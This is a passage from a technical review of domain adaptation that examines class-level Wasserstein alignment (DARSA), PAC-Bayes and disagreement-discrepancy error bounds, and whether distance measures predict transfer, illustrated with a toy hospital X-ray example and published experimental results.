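The preprint by Liu and colleagues turns their subgroup bound into a training method called DARSA, with the classes as subgroups.

1. *Pretraining.* An encoder and a classifier learn from the labelled source data. A second encoder, for the target, starts as a copy of the first.
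2. *Pseudo-labels.* The classifier labels the target examples in each batch, which sorts them into classes.
3. *Class weights.* The source shares w_S^k come from the source labels. The target shares w_T^k start out equal, and the algorithm then estimates them from the model's target predictions.
4. *Source loss.* Training multiplies the loss on each source example of class k by w_T^k / w_S^k. This stands in for the bound's first term, the source error reweighted to the target's class shares.
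5. *Distance loss.* For each class, the algorithm estimates W1 between the source features and the pseudo-labelled target features, and it adds up the results with the target weights. This is the bound's second term.
6. *Clustering losses.* One loss pulls examples with the same label together and pushes examples with different labels apart. The other pulls the average features of each target class towards those of its source counterpart.

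Training repeats steps 2 to 6 on each batch to minimise a weighted sum of these losses. The target encoder is trained on all of these losses except the source loss, which doesn't depend on it.

The first clustering loss is meant to reduce the 4√ε term in the comparison with the marginal distance, which shrinks as the classes become more compact. The loss doesn't correspond to a term of the error bound itself. For a pair with the same label, it is the squared distance between their features. For a pair with different labels, it is max(0, m − squared distance), which is zero once the features are at least √m apart. Most of the digit experiments use m = 30, which puts this threshold at about 5.5. Minimizing W1 alone creates an incentive to shrink all the features. The margin counteracts this incentive, but nothing limits the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

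The second clustering loss supports the distance term because the W1 distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their average features, so W1 can be small only if the averages are close. No loss corresponds to the third term, the joint errors λ_k*. This is harmless for true classes if H contains the constant models, but for pseudo-classes a wrong match would increase λ_k*.

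Estimating the class shares from predictions adds another error. In the toy hospital, half of the target images have a shadow, so the estimated pneumonia share is 50 percent, while the true share is 60 percent under label shift and 42.5 percent under covariate shift. The confusion-matrix method would correct the estimate under label shift but not under covariate shift.

DARSA computes each W1 with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a reward for spreading mass over many pairs of points. This makes the optimal plan much faster to find, because the algorithm only has to rescale the rows and columns of a table until their totals are right. Bobrutsky and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantization-based Bounds on the Wasserstein Metric*, say such methods trade accuracy for computational efficiency. For example, if half of a class lies at 0 and half at 1 in both domains, W1 is zero. But with a very strong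 reward for spreading, the plan sends half of the mass at each position to the other, so the average distance moved over all the mass is 0.5.

Liu and colleagues present the separate encoders as an advantage because they allow a more flexible feature space. With that flexibility, however, two independent encoders can align the wrong classes more easily than one shared encoder can, which is the risk Chuang and colleagues described.

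### DARSA's results on digits and mouse recordings

In the digit experiments, odd digits were three times as common as even ones in one domain, and the proportions were reversed in the other. The table gives target accuracy for DARSA and some competing methods. PixelDA and DRANet are designed specifically for images.

| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | MNIST-M to MNIST | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
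|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 47.9% | 91.5% | 40.8% | 53.7% |
| DANN | 63.1% | 93.0% | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| WDGRL | 60.4% | 93.6% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| PixelDA | 95.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| DRANet | 95.2% | 97.8% | 86.5% | 40.2% |
| DARSA | 96.0% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 90.1% |

DARSA beat WDGRL, which aligns whole domains, by at least 5 points on every task and by more than 25 on three of them. Its lead over the best competitor was under one point on the first two tasks, but 22 points on the SVHN-to-MNIST task.

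If the pretrained network was about as accurate as the one trained only on the source, more than half of the first pseudo-labels were wrong on two of these tasks. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore don't have to reinforce themselves. One possible reason is that the errors were scattered. If 41 percent of the threes get the right label and the rest are spread over the nine other digits, threes may still be the largest group in the pseudo-class "three", and the average features of that pseudo-class may still identify the right source class. In the swapped-label example, by contrast, the mislabeled examples of a class all get the same wrong label.

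Tuning may be another reason. Every method used about 1,000 labelled target examples to choose its settings, and the search for DARSA's settings ran for 20 rounds. Any setting that led training to a wrong match would have scored badly on those examples and been rejected. A hospital without target labels couldn't tune this way. If it had 1,000 randomly chosen labelled examples, it would hardly need the bound, because by Hoeffding's inequality it could pick the best of 20 models and be 95 percent confident that the model's error is at most 5.5 percentage points above its error on the sample.

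The second experiment used recordings from 11 brain regions of 26 mice, some ordinary and some with a mutation used to model bipolar disorder. The network had to predict from one second of brain activity whether the mouse was in its home cage, in an open field or hanging by its tail. DARSA reached 86.6 percent accuracy when transferring from mutant to ordinary mice and 84.8 percent in the other direction. DANN came second with 79.9 and 81.5 percent, and training on the source data alone gave 73.8 and 70.4 percent. The two resampled data sets hold 27,000 one-second windows, but windows from the same mouse are not independent, so they provide much weaker evidence than 27,000 independent windows would.

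The preprint includes no experiments that remove DARSA's losses one at a time, so readers can't tell from its results how much of the gain comes from the class distances, the reweighting or the clustering. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Liu and colleagues report that experiments confirm the need for a correction when subgroup weights shift. They also call the algorithm competitive under label shift, a more modest claim than the preprint's "state-of-the-art".

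The preprint plots the source loss and the distance for the four digit tasks as evidence that the subgroup bound is smaller than the marginal one. The plots omit the joint-error term. The preprint also defines the distance with pseudo-labels, so a small plotted distance could come from good alignment or from a wrong match.

### Fewer examples in each distance

Networks train on small batches, and splitting each batch by class leaves even fewer samples for estimating each distance. In a batch of 256 digits, a digit that makes up 5 percent of the data appears about 13 times. A batch of 64 random X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2 percent of images show pneumonia, has a 46 percent chance of containing no pneumonia cases. With 65 equally common classes and 32 examples from each domain, only about ten classes on average appear in both sets. The algorithm cannot compute a distance for the other classes,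 so it leaves them out of that training step.

Estimates for the classes that do appear can be much too high. Suppose a class has the same distribution in both domains, so the true W1 is zero, and its 128 features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two random examples are then about 1.6 apart. This distance varies so little between pairs that even the best matching of 13 source examples with 13 target examples has an average distance of more than 1.

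Better estimators can't help much in the worst case. *Critical-Grid Debiasing and Transport Certificates for Supercritical Minimax Wasserstein Distance Estimation* (2026) compares the error of the usual estimate, which shrinks as N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions, with a lower limit of (N log N)^(−1/d). For 10,000 examples and 128 dimensions, (N log N)^(−1/d) is less than 2 percent smaller than N^(−1/d). More compact classes do help, so DARSA's first clustering loss may also reduce the sampling error.

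In *Variance Matters*, Napoli and White (2026) reduce the random noise between batches by sampling from clusters. They divide each domain into as many clusters as there are examples in a batch, draw one example from each cluster and weight it by the cluster's size. Suppose half of the examples have a feature value of 0 and half have 1. The average of two random examples is 0, ½ or 1, but one example from each half always gives the correct average of ½. In general, only the variation within clusters still adds noise.

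The method chooses clusters that minimise this remaining noise, with a penalty on large clusters. It updates them every 100 training steps as the features change. In a simulation with 1,000 whale recordings and batches of 256, stratified sampling cut the variance of the estimated average features about 50-fold. Napoli and White then trained networks to align the domains using either the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or covariances (CORAL). The table shows target accuracy with random and stratified batches.

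| Data | Source only | MMD, random | MMD, stratified | CORAL, random | CORAL, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | 91.6% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Whale recordings | 84.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Dog breeds | 58.6% | 64.4% | 71.6% | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| Office-Home | 43.6% | 44.3% | 44.6% | 47.3% | 50.7% |

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Napoli and White tuned every method on source labels only. Stratified batches made no significant difference to networks trained without alignment, which suggests the gains came from the alignment loss. But the distance between the domains after training was about the same with either kind of batch. Napoli and White conclude that less noise makes training more stable but doesn't lead to closer alignment. Stratified batches also increased training time on the tumour images from 3 to 36 minutes.

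These results don't carry over directly to class distances, because the clusters are groups of similar features, not classes, and neither MMD nor CORAL is W1. A hospital could stratify its source batches by diagnosis so that every batch contains pneumonia cases, but it would again need pseudo-labels to stratify the target batches. Stratifying also wouldn't remove the inflation of W1 in high dimensions.

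### Small subgroups with known members

Subgroups based on age, ancestry or scanner type don't need pseudo-labels, because the hospital already knows who belongs to each one. But some of these subgroups are small, and Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* that most leading adaptation methods were designed for large datasets, such as image collections.

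Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups*, seek a prediction model for the small subgroup of a target that also has a large one, with no labels for either. A model trained on both together would mostly fit the majority, and the minority alone has too few examples to train a model with many inputs. Their method first estimates a model for the majority and then estimates only how the minority's model differs from it. If each model has 1,000 coefficients and the two differ in ten, only those ten differences have to be estimated from the small sample.

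If the two models differ in most coefficients, borrowing from the majority can make the minority's model worse. Researchers usually detect this harm by comparing the candidate models on labelled target data. Zhou and colleagues instead build a separate reference estimate for the minority, which is noisy but approximately unbiased, and give more weight to the candidate that agrees with it more closely.

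The method needs no target labels because it assumes covariate shift within each subgroup. It corrects for the shift by reweighting source patients and by predicting the missing outcomes, and it still works if the model for one of these corrections is misspecified. The paper applies the method to the genetic risk of type 2 diabetes and to the stability of mutated proteins, where experiments in acidic conditions form the small subgroup. The method estimates a model, not a distance, so it doesn't make the subgroup bound computable. If the relation between measurements and outcomes changes between the domains, neither correction fixes the resulting error.

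### Limiting the errors in pseudo-labels

*Confidence filtering* keeps only the pseudo-labels the model is most certain of. *From Entanglement to Alignment* (2025), a method for time series, separates pseudo-labels by confidence so that errors don't accumulate during training. This assumes that confident predictions on the target are more often right, which is false in the swapped-label example. If the engineer keeps only scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, a fifth of the target remains, and every pseudo-label in it is wrong.

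Filtering also doesn't bound the error on the whole target, because the hospital knows nothing about the examples it discards. If it keeps a fifth of the target examples, the model could be wrong on all the others, so any bound on the whole target's error must be at least 0.8.

Changed class shares can also make a model confidently wrong. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, point out that a source classifier's decisions are then biased for the target. Suppose a kind of image is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia. At the first hospital, where 20 percent of patients have pneumonia, the model should predict "no pneumonia" for this image with 80 percent confidence. At a second hospital, where 60 percent have it, that prediction is wrong 60 percent of the time. Multiplying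 the odds of pneumonia by 6, the ratio of the two class weights found earlier (3 and 0.5), corrects the probability from 20 to 60 percent, but this correction is valid only under label shift.

A few target labels can be enough to determine which classes match. In the swapped-label example, the pseudo-labels are either all right or all wrong, so one diagnosis shows which. With ten digits there are millions of possible matchings, but if each target cluster contains a single digit, one label per cluster identifies the right matching. Real clusters are mixed, so the hospital needs a random sample of labels to estimate how often the pseudo-labels are wrong. If ten randomly chosen pseudo-labels are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. If 100 are all correct, it could be as high as 3 percent.

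*The expansion assumption* replaces labels with a condition on how the examples of each class lie relative to one another. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to prove that a classifier trained on the source can pass its labels on to the target, and that the resulting model can outperform that classifier. Two examples count as neighbours if small changes, such as a slight crop or a change in brightness, can make them nearly identical. The definition pools the source and target examples of each class and gives each domain half of the weight. The class expands by a factor c > 1 if, for every set A of its examples with at most half of the weight, A and its neighbours in the class together have at least c times the weight of A or make up the whole class.

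A simplified argument shows why this helps. Let A be the examples of the class that the model misclassifies, and suppose the model makes no errors on the source data, so A has at most half of the weight.

1. By expansion, correctly classified neighbours of A have a weight of at least (c − 1) times that of A, unless A and its neighbours make up the whole class.
2. Each of these neighbours gets a different prediction from some example in A. If examples with such a disagreeing neighbour make up a share s of the class, with s below ½, the whole-class case cannot occur, and the weight of A is at most s/(c − 1).
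3. Since the target has half of the weight, the target error on this class is at most 2s/(c − 1).

If c is 3 and 1 percent of examples have a neighbour with a different prediction, the target error is at most 1 percent. If c is 1.1 instead, the bound rises to 20 percent. An engineer can lower s without labels by training the network to give the same prediction for an image and its altered copies.

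The hospital can't confirm c from unlabelled data, though, because its definition refers to the true classes. If a class has no neighbouring examples across the two domains, its target half doesn't expand, and the model can be wrong on every example in that half while s stays at zero. This happens with the raw inputs of the swapped-label example, where the source ends at 0 and the target begins at 1.

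## How tight the bounds are when computed

In the toy hospital example, a table of 1,000 patients gives every term of a bound, but hardly anyone has computed every term for neural networks and real images. Breitholtz and Johansson found no fully computed bound in their 2023 survey, so they computed four, under conditions chosen to favour a tight result.

### Four bounds in PAC-Bayes form

Under covariate shift and overlap, three of the 25 surveyed bounds need no target labels. Two of them limit the sampling error using a measure of the model class's complexity that nobody can compute for a neural network. The VC dimension could replace that measure, but it is usually so large that the bound becomes uninformative. Breitholtz and Johansson rewrote these two bounds in PAC-Bayes form, which the third already had. For comparison, they added an older PAC-Bayes bound that needs target labels, and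 supplied the labels.

Like the partial-transport bound, the PAC-Bayes guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution, called the posterior. Here, each draw is the trained weights plus random noise. The bound grows with the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, a distribution that doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound. The further training moves the weights from the prior, the more opportunity it has had to fit chance patterns in the sample.

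The importance-weighted version reweights the source examples as the toy hospital did under covariate shift. Let β be the largest weight and m the number of labelled source examples used to compute the bound. For any γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average target error ≤ (1/γ) · (weighted source error) + β · [KL + log(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)m].

The factor β comes from one step in the proof. The PAC-Bayes theorem requires a loss of at most 1, but a weighted loss can be as high as β. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore divide the loss by β, apply the theorem, and multiply the resulting bound by β, including its sampling term.

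The other bounds treat the shift differently. Two of them use the fact that, with two classes, the average error equals the rate at which two networks drawn from the posterior are both wrong, plus half the rate at which they disagree.

| Bound | Correction for the shift | What made it loose |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds half the change in the disagreement rate | The change in shared errors, which requires target labels |
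| Multiplicative | Measures disagreement on the target and multiplies shared source errors by β | β multiplies both the shared errors and the KL term |
| Importance-weighted | Weights each source error separately | β multiplies the KL term |
| MMD | Adds the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of images | The distance itself, which training the network cannot reduce |

### Multiplying the sampling error by the shift

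Suppose m is 20,000, δ is 0.05, γ is ½ and the source error is 5 percent with or without weights. The table compares a bound that adds 0.2 for the shift with one that multiplies the sampling term by β = 11.

| KL divergence | No shift | Shift term of 0.2 added | Sampling term multiplied by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

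When the KL divergence rises from 400 to 800, the additive bound increases by 0.04 and the importance-weighted bound, which multiplies the sampling error, increases by 0.44. But when the KL divergence is 4, there is almost no sampling error to multiply, and the importance-weighted bound is much tighter than the additive one.

Ordinary training easily produces a large KL divergence. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.03, moving 60,000 weights by only about 0.0035 each gives a divergence of about 400. A prior chosen without data will be much further from the trained network than that.

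A data-dependent prior reduces the distance between prior and posterior. Breitholtz and Johansson split the source data at random and trained the network on one part for a single pass to get the centre of the prior. They then continued training on all the source data for up to five passes and computed the bound on the part that the prior had not used. The guarantee remains valid because the prior is independent of those examples, even though the posterior is not. But examples used for the prior no longer count towards m, and on the digits, the lowest bound rose again when a large share of the data went to the prior.

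### Results on digits and chest X-rays

In the digit task, the network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Both domains mixed MNIST with MNIST-M. The source took 1/12 of the zeros from MNIST-M, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines, and the target received the remaining images. The zeros from MNIST-M have the largest weight, 11, because they are eleven times as common in the target as in the source.

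For the X-ray task, the source combined the CheXpert collection with 20 percent of ChestX-ray14. The remaining 89,696 ChestX-ray14 images were the target. The network had to recognise images with no finding. The largest weight was again about 11. Breitholtz and Johansson tested a small convolutional network, a fully connected one and the larger ResNet50, mostly on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks without data-dependent priors, which brought some of them below 1. The additive bound was the tightest overall on both tasks, but it relied on the target labels. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and it was the tightest that a hospital without target labels could compute.

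The multiplicative bound was generally higher because it applies the largest weight to every shared error. Suppose a digit network makes all its mistakes on MNIST zeros, which are one-eleventh as common in the target as in the source. Importance weighting divides those errors by 11, while the multiplicative bound multiplies them by 11. The MMD bound started high because the images themselves differ so much between the domains. As training went on, the KL divergence grew and raised all four bounds.

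These results were achieved in 2023 under generous conditions. Breitholtz and Johansson built the domains so that covariate shift and overlap held, and they used the exact weights, which a hospital would have to estimate. The X-ray task is easier still. CheXpert images never occur in the target, so their weight is zero, and the weighted source error depends only on the labelled ChestX-ray14 images, which come from the target distribution. A hospital with 10,000 such images held out of training could instead test its finished network on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, it could be 95 percent confident that the true error was at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error.

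### Learning the weights from data

In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) computed an importance-weighted PAC-Bayes bound, using a second network to learn the importance weights. The classifier was small, with two hidden layers of 128 units, and only its last layer had random weights. All six tasks used tabular data. In one, the classifier predicted whether a bank's customers would subscribe to a product, with earlier months as the source and later months as the target. In the other five, it predicted income from census records, with one US state as the source and another as the target.

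Across the six tasks, the median bound was 0.298, well below 1. But the bound often failed to hold, despite its stated confidence of 95 percent. Enabe and Provasi ran each task with ten random seeds. The bound held in every run on three tasks, in 40 percent of runs on the Florida-to-Alaska task, in 30 percent on the California-to-South Dakota task, and in none on the bank data.

The failures occurred on tasks where class shares changed. The three tasks without failures had almost no change, while the share of bank customers who subscribed rose from 8.7 to 50.6 percent. Enabe and Provasi conclude that the covariate shift assumption did not hold. That is plausible, especially for the bank data, but class shares can also change under covariate shift, as in the toy hospital, where the share of patients with pneumonia rose from 20 to 42.5 percent. The learned weights may also have been wrong,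 and the calculation capped them at 5, which lowers the estimated error wherever the true ratio is higher. The computed bound has no term for either problem.

### Searching for a critic that disagrees on the target

Breitholtz and Johansson limited the average error over a distribution of networks. Rosenfeld and Garg instead bounded the error of one trained network h, and they did not need density ratios. Where the Ben-David bound uses the worst pair of models, they keep h fixed and search only for the other model, which they call the critic. The disagreement discrepancy between h and a critic h′ is

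Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If the true labels take the place of h′, this is exactly the target error of h minus its source error. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where the first two terms on the right are measured on n_S source and n_T target examples. The procedure has four steps:

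1. Freeze the trained network and record its features, or its logits (the scores from which it picks a class), for source and target examples.
2. Train a linear critic on them to give the same predictions as h on the source and different ones on the target.
3. Repeat this with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out examples.
4. Add the source error, the discrepancy and the sampling term.

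For the toy hospital, the best critic is "never pneumonia". It disagrees with the shadow rule on 20 percent of source images and 50 percent of target images, so the bound is 8 + 30 = 38 percent before the sampling term. All three targets contain the same images and get the same bound. It holds for each of them, since their true errors are 12.5, 14 and 32.5 percent. The Ben-David bound was 58.5 percent for the target under covariate shift.

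The method fails if the second hospital has the same images as the first but fewer of the shadows are pneumonia. No critic can then disagree with h more often on the target than on the source, so the bound is 8 percent while the true error is 16 percent. The assumption that replaces λ* also cannot be checked without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. Their defence is that real labels are not chosen to make h fail, whereas the critic is trained to find labels that do. They also cite evidence that a linear function of a network's features can classify well even after a large shift. If so, a linear critic is flexible enough to find a labelling that is worse for h than the real one.

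### How often the disagreement bound held

The tests covered 11 image datasets, with shifts such as new hospitals, later satellite images, sketches in place of photographs, and new subtypes of the same objects. Rosenfeld and Garg reported results separately for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, such as DANN. The reported percentages are consistent with 90 combinations of shift and training method without adversarial training and 60 with it. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the bound held at δ = 0.01. The last row shows the estimator of Garg and colleagues, which counts how many predictions on the target data exceed a confidence threshold set on the source data.

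| Method | Distance, other training | Held, other training | Distance, adversarial | Held, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |

With a critic on the logits, the bound typically overestimated the error by about 15 points and failed in one of 90 cases. It is far from exact but still informative for ordinary deep networks under natural shifts, even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 percent. Sampling error accounts for part of the gap. Some target sets contained only 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

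Restricting the critic to the logits tightens the bound because it leaves the critic fewer ways to disagree with the classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried restricting it to a few main directions of variation in the features. The bound kept falling but eventually became invalid.

Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted the failures under adversarial training. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier that assigns an example to the target whenever the critic and h disagree, and its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. If training keeps every such classifier at or below 55 percent accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.1, whatever the true labels are. For the shifted representation in the swapped-label example, the discrepancy is always zero, so the bound is 0 even though the target error is 1.

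### A better critic can raise or lower the bound

Two papers from 2025 changed how the critic learns, and their changes pull in opposite directions.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that the original critic is needlessly pessimistic where the domains overlap, because it is trained there to both agree and disagree with h on similar inputs. They train a domain classifier and multiply the disagreement loss on each target example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, so an example equally likely to come from either domain gets half weight. This also requires assuming that, within the overlap, h makes errors no more often on the target than on the source.

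Without adversarial training and with critics on the logits, the bounds' average distance from the true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9 to 93.4 percent. At δ = 0.01, at most about 1 percent of bounds should fail, and 6.6 percent did. Mishra and Liu's version therefore predicts accuracy better but no longer meets the stated guarantee. They suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

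*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* identifies the opposite fault, that the critic can disagree with h too little. The number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's weights, so Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic by minimising a smooth substitute. The substitute compares the critic's score for the class that h predicts with the average score of the other classes, but the critic disagrees with h if even one other class scores higher.

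The 2025 paper proves that with more than two classes, this difference can matter even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. With ten classes, the substitute favours agreement on inputs between about 0.56 and 1 times as common in the source as in the target, although disagreement there would raise the discrepancy. Suppose such inputs make up 40 percent of the target and 28 percent of the source. The critic can then miss 12 percentage points of discrepancy, which makes the bound too low by the same amount.

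The proposed replacement loss penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the class predicted by h. In a rerun of the original experiments with 130 combinations of shift and model, critics trained with this loss achieved the largest discrepancy in almost 80 percent of cases. The resulting bounds are higher but more reliable. For small values of δ, bounds computed with either loss still exceeded their guaranteed failure rate. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but their check left out adversarially trained networks, which the rerun included. This may explain some of the difference.

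### Wasserstein bounds

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no complete Wasserstein bound computed for a modern network. The survey by Breitholtz and Johansson rates the distances in its Wasserstein bounds as tractable, but each bound also has a term that requires target labels. The 2025 bound by Naram and colleagues is closer to computable because it needs no correction for estimating the true W1. However, its reference-classifier term still requires target labels, and the experiments compare accuracies instead of computing the full bound. The plots for DARSA leave out the joint-error term.

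The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) experiment indirectly indicates how tight a computed Wasserstein bound would be. The distance term already dominated the MMD bound, and replacing MMD with W1 could only have raised that bound, because W1 is never smaller than MMD when both use the same kernel distance. Estimating W1 from samples in high dimensions would add further error. The experiment used raw images, and a distance between learned features could be much smaller, but the covariate shift assumption may not hold for those features.

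## Whether tighter bounds and smaller distances predict better transfer

The distances in the theorems have mostly done poorly when researchers have used them to rank networks and datasets or as training objectives. A bound might work for either purpose even if it is too loose to certify an error.

### Why a looser bound can rank better

In the toy hospital, the looser bounds rank the three targets more accurately than the tighter ones. The true errors under covariate, label and conditional shift are 12.5, 14 and 32.5 percent, and the marginal Wasserstein bounds are 88.5, 90 and 108.5 percent. Each bound is 76 points above the true error, so the bounds rank the targets correctly, even though the last one is vacuous because it exceeds 100 percent. The class-level bounds are much tighter, at 24.5, 14 and 36.5 percent, but they wrongly rank label shift as easier than covariate shift.

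Whether a bound ranks candidates correctly depends on how much its slack varies between them, not on how large the slack is. Here the slack of the class-level bound varies from 0 to 12 points, while the true errors of the first two targets differ by only 1.5 points.

The marginal bound ranks the three targets correctly only because of λ*. The source error and the distance term add up to 68 percent for every target. The shadow rule is also the best joint model, so λ* includes the target error that the bound is meant to predict. Without target labels, the hospital couldn't compute λ* and would have the same number for all three targets.

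Similarly, when the hospital compares models on a single target, models that belong to one class and use the same features share one distance and one λ*, so the marginal bound ranks them by source error alone. The distance can change the ranking only if each model has its own representation.

The class-level bound can change how models rank even on fixed features, because it reweights the class errors. The earlier model, with errors of 1 and 20 percent on the two classes, goes from 6.7 to 14.3 percent error overall when only the class shares change, from 70/30 to 30/70. A model that is wrong on 10 percent of each class has a higher source error but a lower target error. The class distances are zero, so the class-level bound equals the target error and is lower for this second model.

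### Ranking 12,000 networks

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested how well the Ben-David bounds rank real networks. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers without alignment on three multi-domain collections: digits rotated by different angles (RotatedMNIST), photographs from four sources (VLCS), and a mix of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS). For each choice of training domains, they trained 100 networks with random settings, then measured each network's error on domains it had never seen.

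They computed the distances in each network's own features and used target labels to compute λ*. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the target error, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Predictor | With λ* | Without λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with HΔH-divergence, single-source form | 0.509 | 0.152 |
| Bound with HΔH-divergence, several-source form | 0.496 | 0.136 |
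| Bound with the older divergence from 2006 | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| Source error alone | – | 0.712 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) of the target predictions | – | 0.734 |

A hospital without target labels can compute only the right-hand column. In that column, the bound ranks networks much less accurately than the source error alone, even though the source error is one of its terms. The single-source sum ranks them about as poorly as its divergence alone (0.154), which suggests that variation in the distance outweighs the differences in source error.

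The theorem gives the distance a fixed weight, but Vedantam and colleagues also fitted the weight by regression. With one weight for all collections and domains, the source error and the single-source HΔH-divergence together reached a correlation of 0.336, still well below that of the source error alone. With a separate weight for each combination of collection and domains, the correlation rose to 0.772. The distance therefore carries some information about transfer, but the accuracy lost per unit of distance differs from one shift to the next. Fitting the weight for a particular shift requires target labels.

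The bounds were loose mainly because the divergence was large, while λ* was small. A classifier could easily separate source features from target features, yet many of the networks did well on the target. Features can differ between domains in a direction that the label predictor does not use, as with the X-ray markers.

Vedantam and colleagues also found that tighter bounds do not necessarily rank better. On the rotated digits, the several-source bound was close to the true error and had a correlation of 0.422. On VLCS, where the bound was looser, the correlation was higher, at 0.567. They point out that a bound's variance matters as well as its average excess over the true error. However, this comparison covers only two collections, which differ in much more than the tightness of the bound.

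No theorem supports entropy as a predictor of transfer. Its small lead over source error came from the digits, where entropy's correlation was 0.853 and source error's was 0.744. On VLCS and PACS, source error ranked the networks better than entropy did.

### Predicting the size of the drop

A ranking doesn't show how many points of accuracy the hospital will lose. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether distances can predict that loss. They took 12 kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied artificial changes such as blur to the images. For each change, they measured the distance between the original and altered images and the drop in accuracy, then fitted a line to predict the drop from the distance. They used this line to predict accuracy on six natural shifts, including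 video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

As an alternative to a distance, they used the difference between a network's average confidence on the source and on the target. If the network gives its chosen class an average probability of 90 percent on the source and 70 percent on the target, the difference is 20 points. They fitted a line to this difference in the same way.

On new kinds of artificial change, accuracy predictions based on the Fréchet distance and on the difference in confidence were both off by 3.9 points on average. The Fréchet distance is a Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions fitted to the features. On the natural shifts, the difference in confidence was off by 5.0 points and the maximum mean discrepancy by about 10. None of the distances beat using the network's average confidence on the target as its predicted accuracy, which was off by 9.2 points.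 Domain classifiers, which estimate the Ben-David divergence, did not significantly improve on assuming no drop in accuracy, which was off by 23 points.

The likely explanation is that a line fitted to blurred photographs has the wrong slope for sketches, which matches the regressions of Vedantam and colleagues. Guillory and colleagues report errors in predicted accuracy here, so a distance that did badly in their test might still rank the natural shifts in roughly the right order.

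The difference in confidence can also mispredict the drop in accuracy. It was off by 38.9 points on a set of photographs that other researchers had collected because a classifier got them wrong. In the swapped-label example, the shifted features have the same distribution in both domains, so the average confidence is the same too. The method would predict no drop in accuracy, but the error rises from 0 to 1.

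### Distances between labelled datasets

These distances ignore labels. When the target has labels too, a distance can take the classes into account. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, define one for choosing which dataset to train on before fine-tuning on the target. In its simplest form, moving a source example (x, y) to a target example (x′, y′) costs

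d(x, x′) + W1(P_S^y, P_T^y′).

The second part is the distance between the features of the two classes. It replaces the label loss used in joint transport and allows comparisons between datasets with entirely different classes, such as letters and digits.

Unlike the class distance in the class-level bound, this cost does not depend on the names of the classes. In the swapped-label example, the shifted features with source label 0 and those with target label 1 both fill the lower half of the interval. The best transport plan therefore moves nothing, and the dataset distance is zero although the target error is 1. This is harmless if the engineer fine-tunes on target labels, because fine-tuning can rename the classes, but the distance would give a hospital without target labels no sign of the error.

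Alvarez-Melis and Fusi compared the distance with how much pretraining on the source changed target error. They used five collections of small images (digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing), altered versions of two image collections, and seven text collections with 100 labelled examples per target class. In each case they found a strong and significant correlation. Surprisingly, handwritten letters were closer to the MNIST digits than the USPS digits were, and they were also the best source for MNIST.

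These results show that a class-aware distance can predict transfer after fine-tuning. The main experiments don't compare it with a transport distance on the features alone, so it's unclear whether using the labels improves the prediction.

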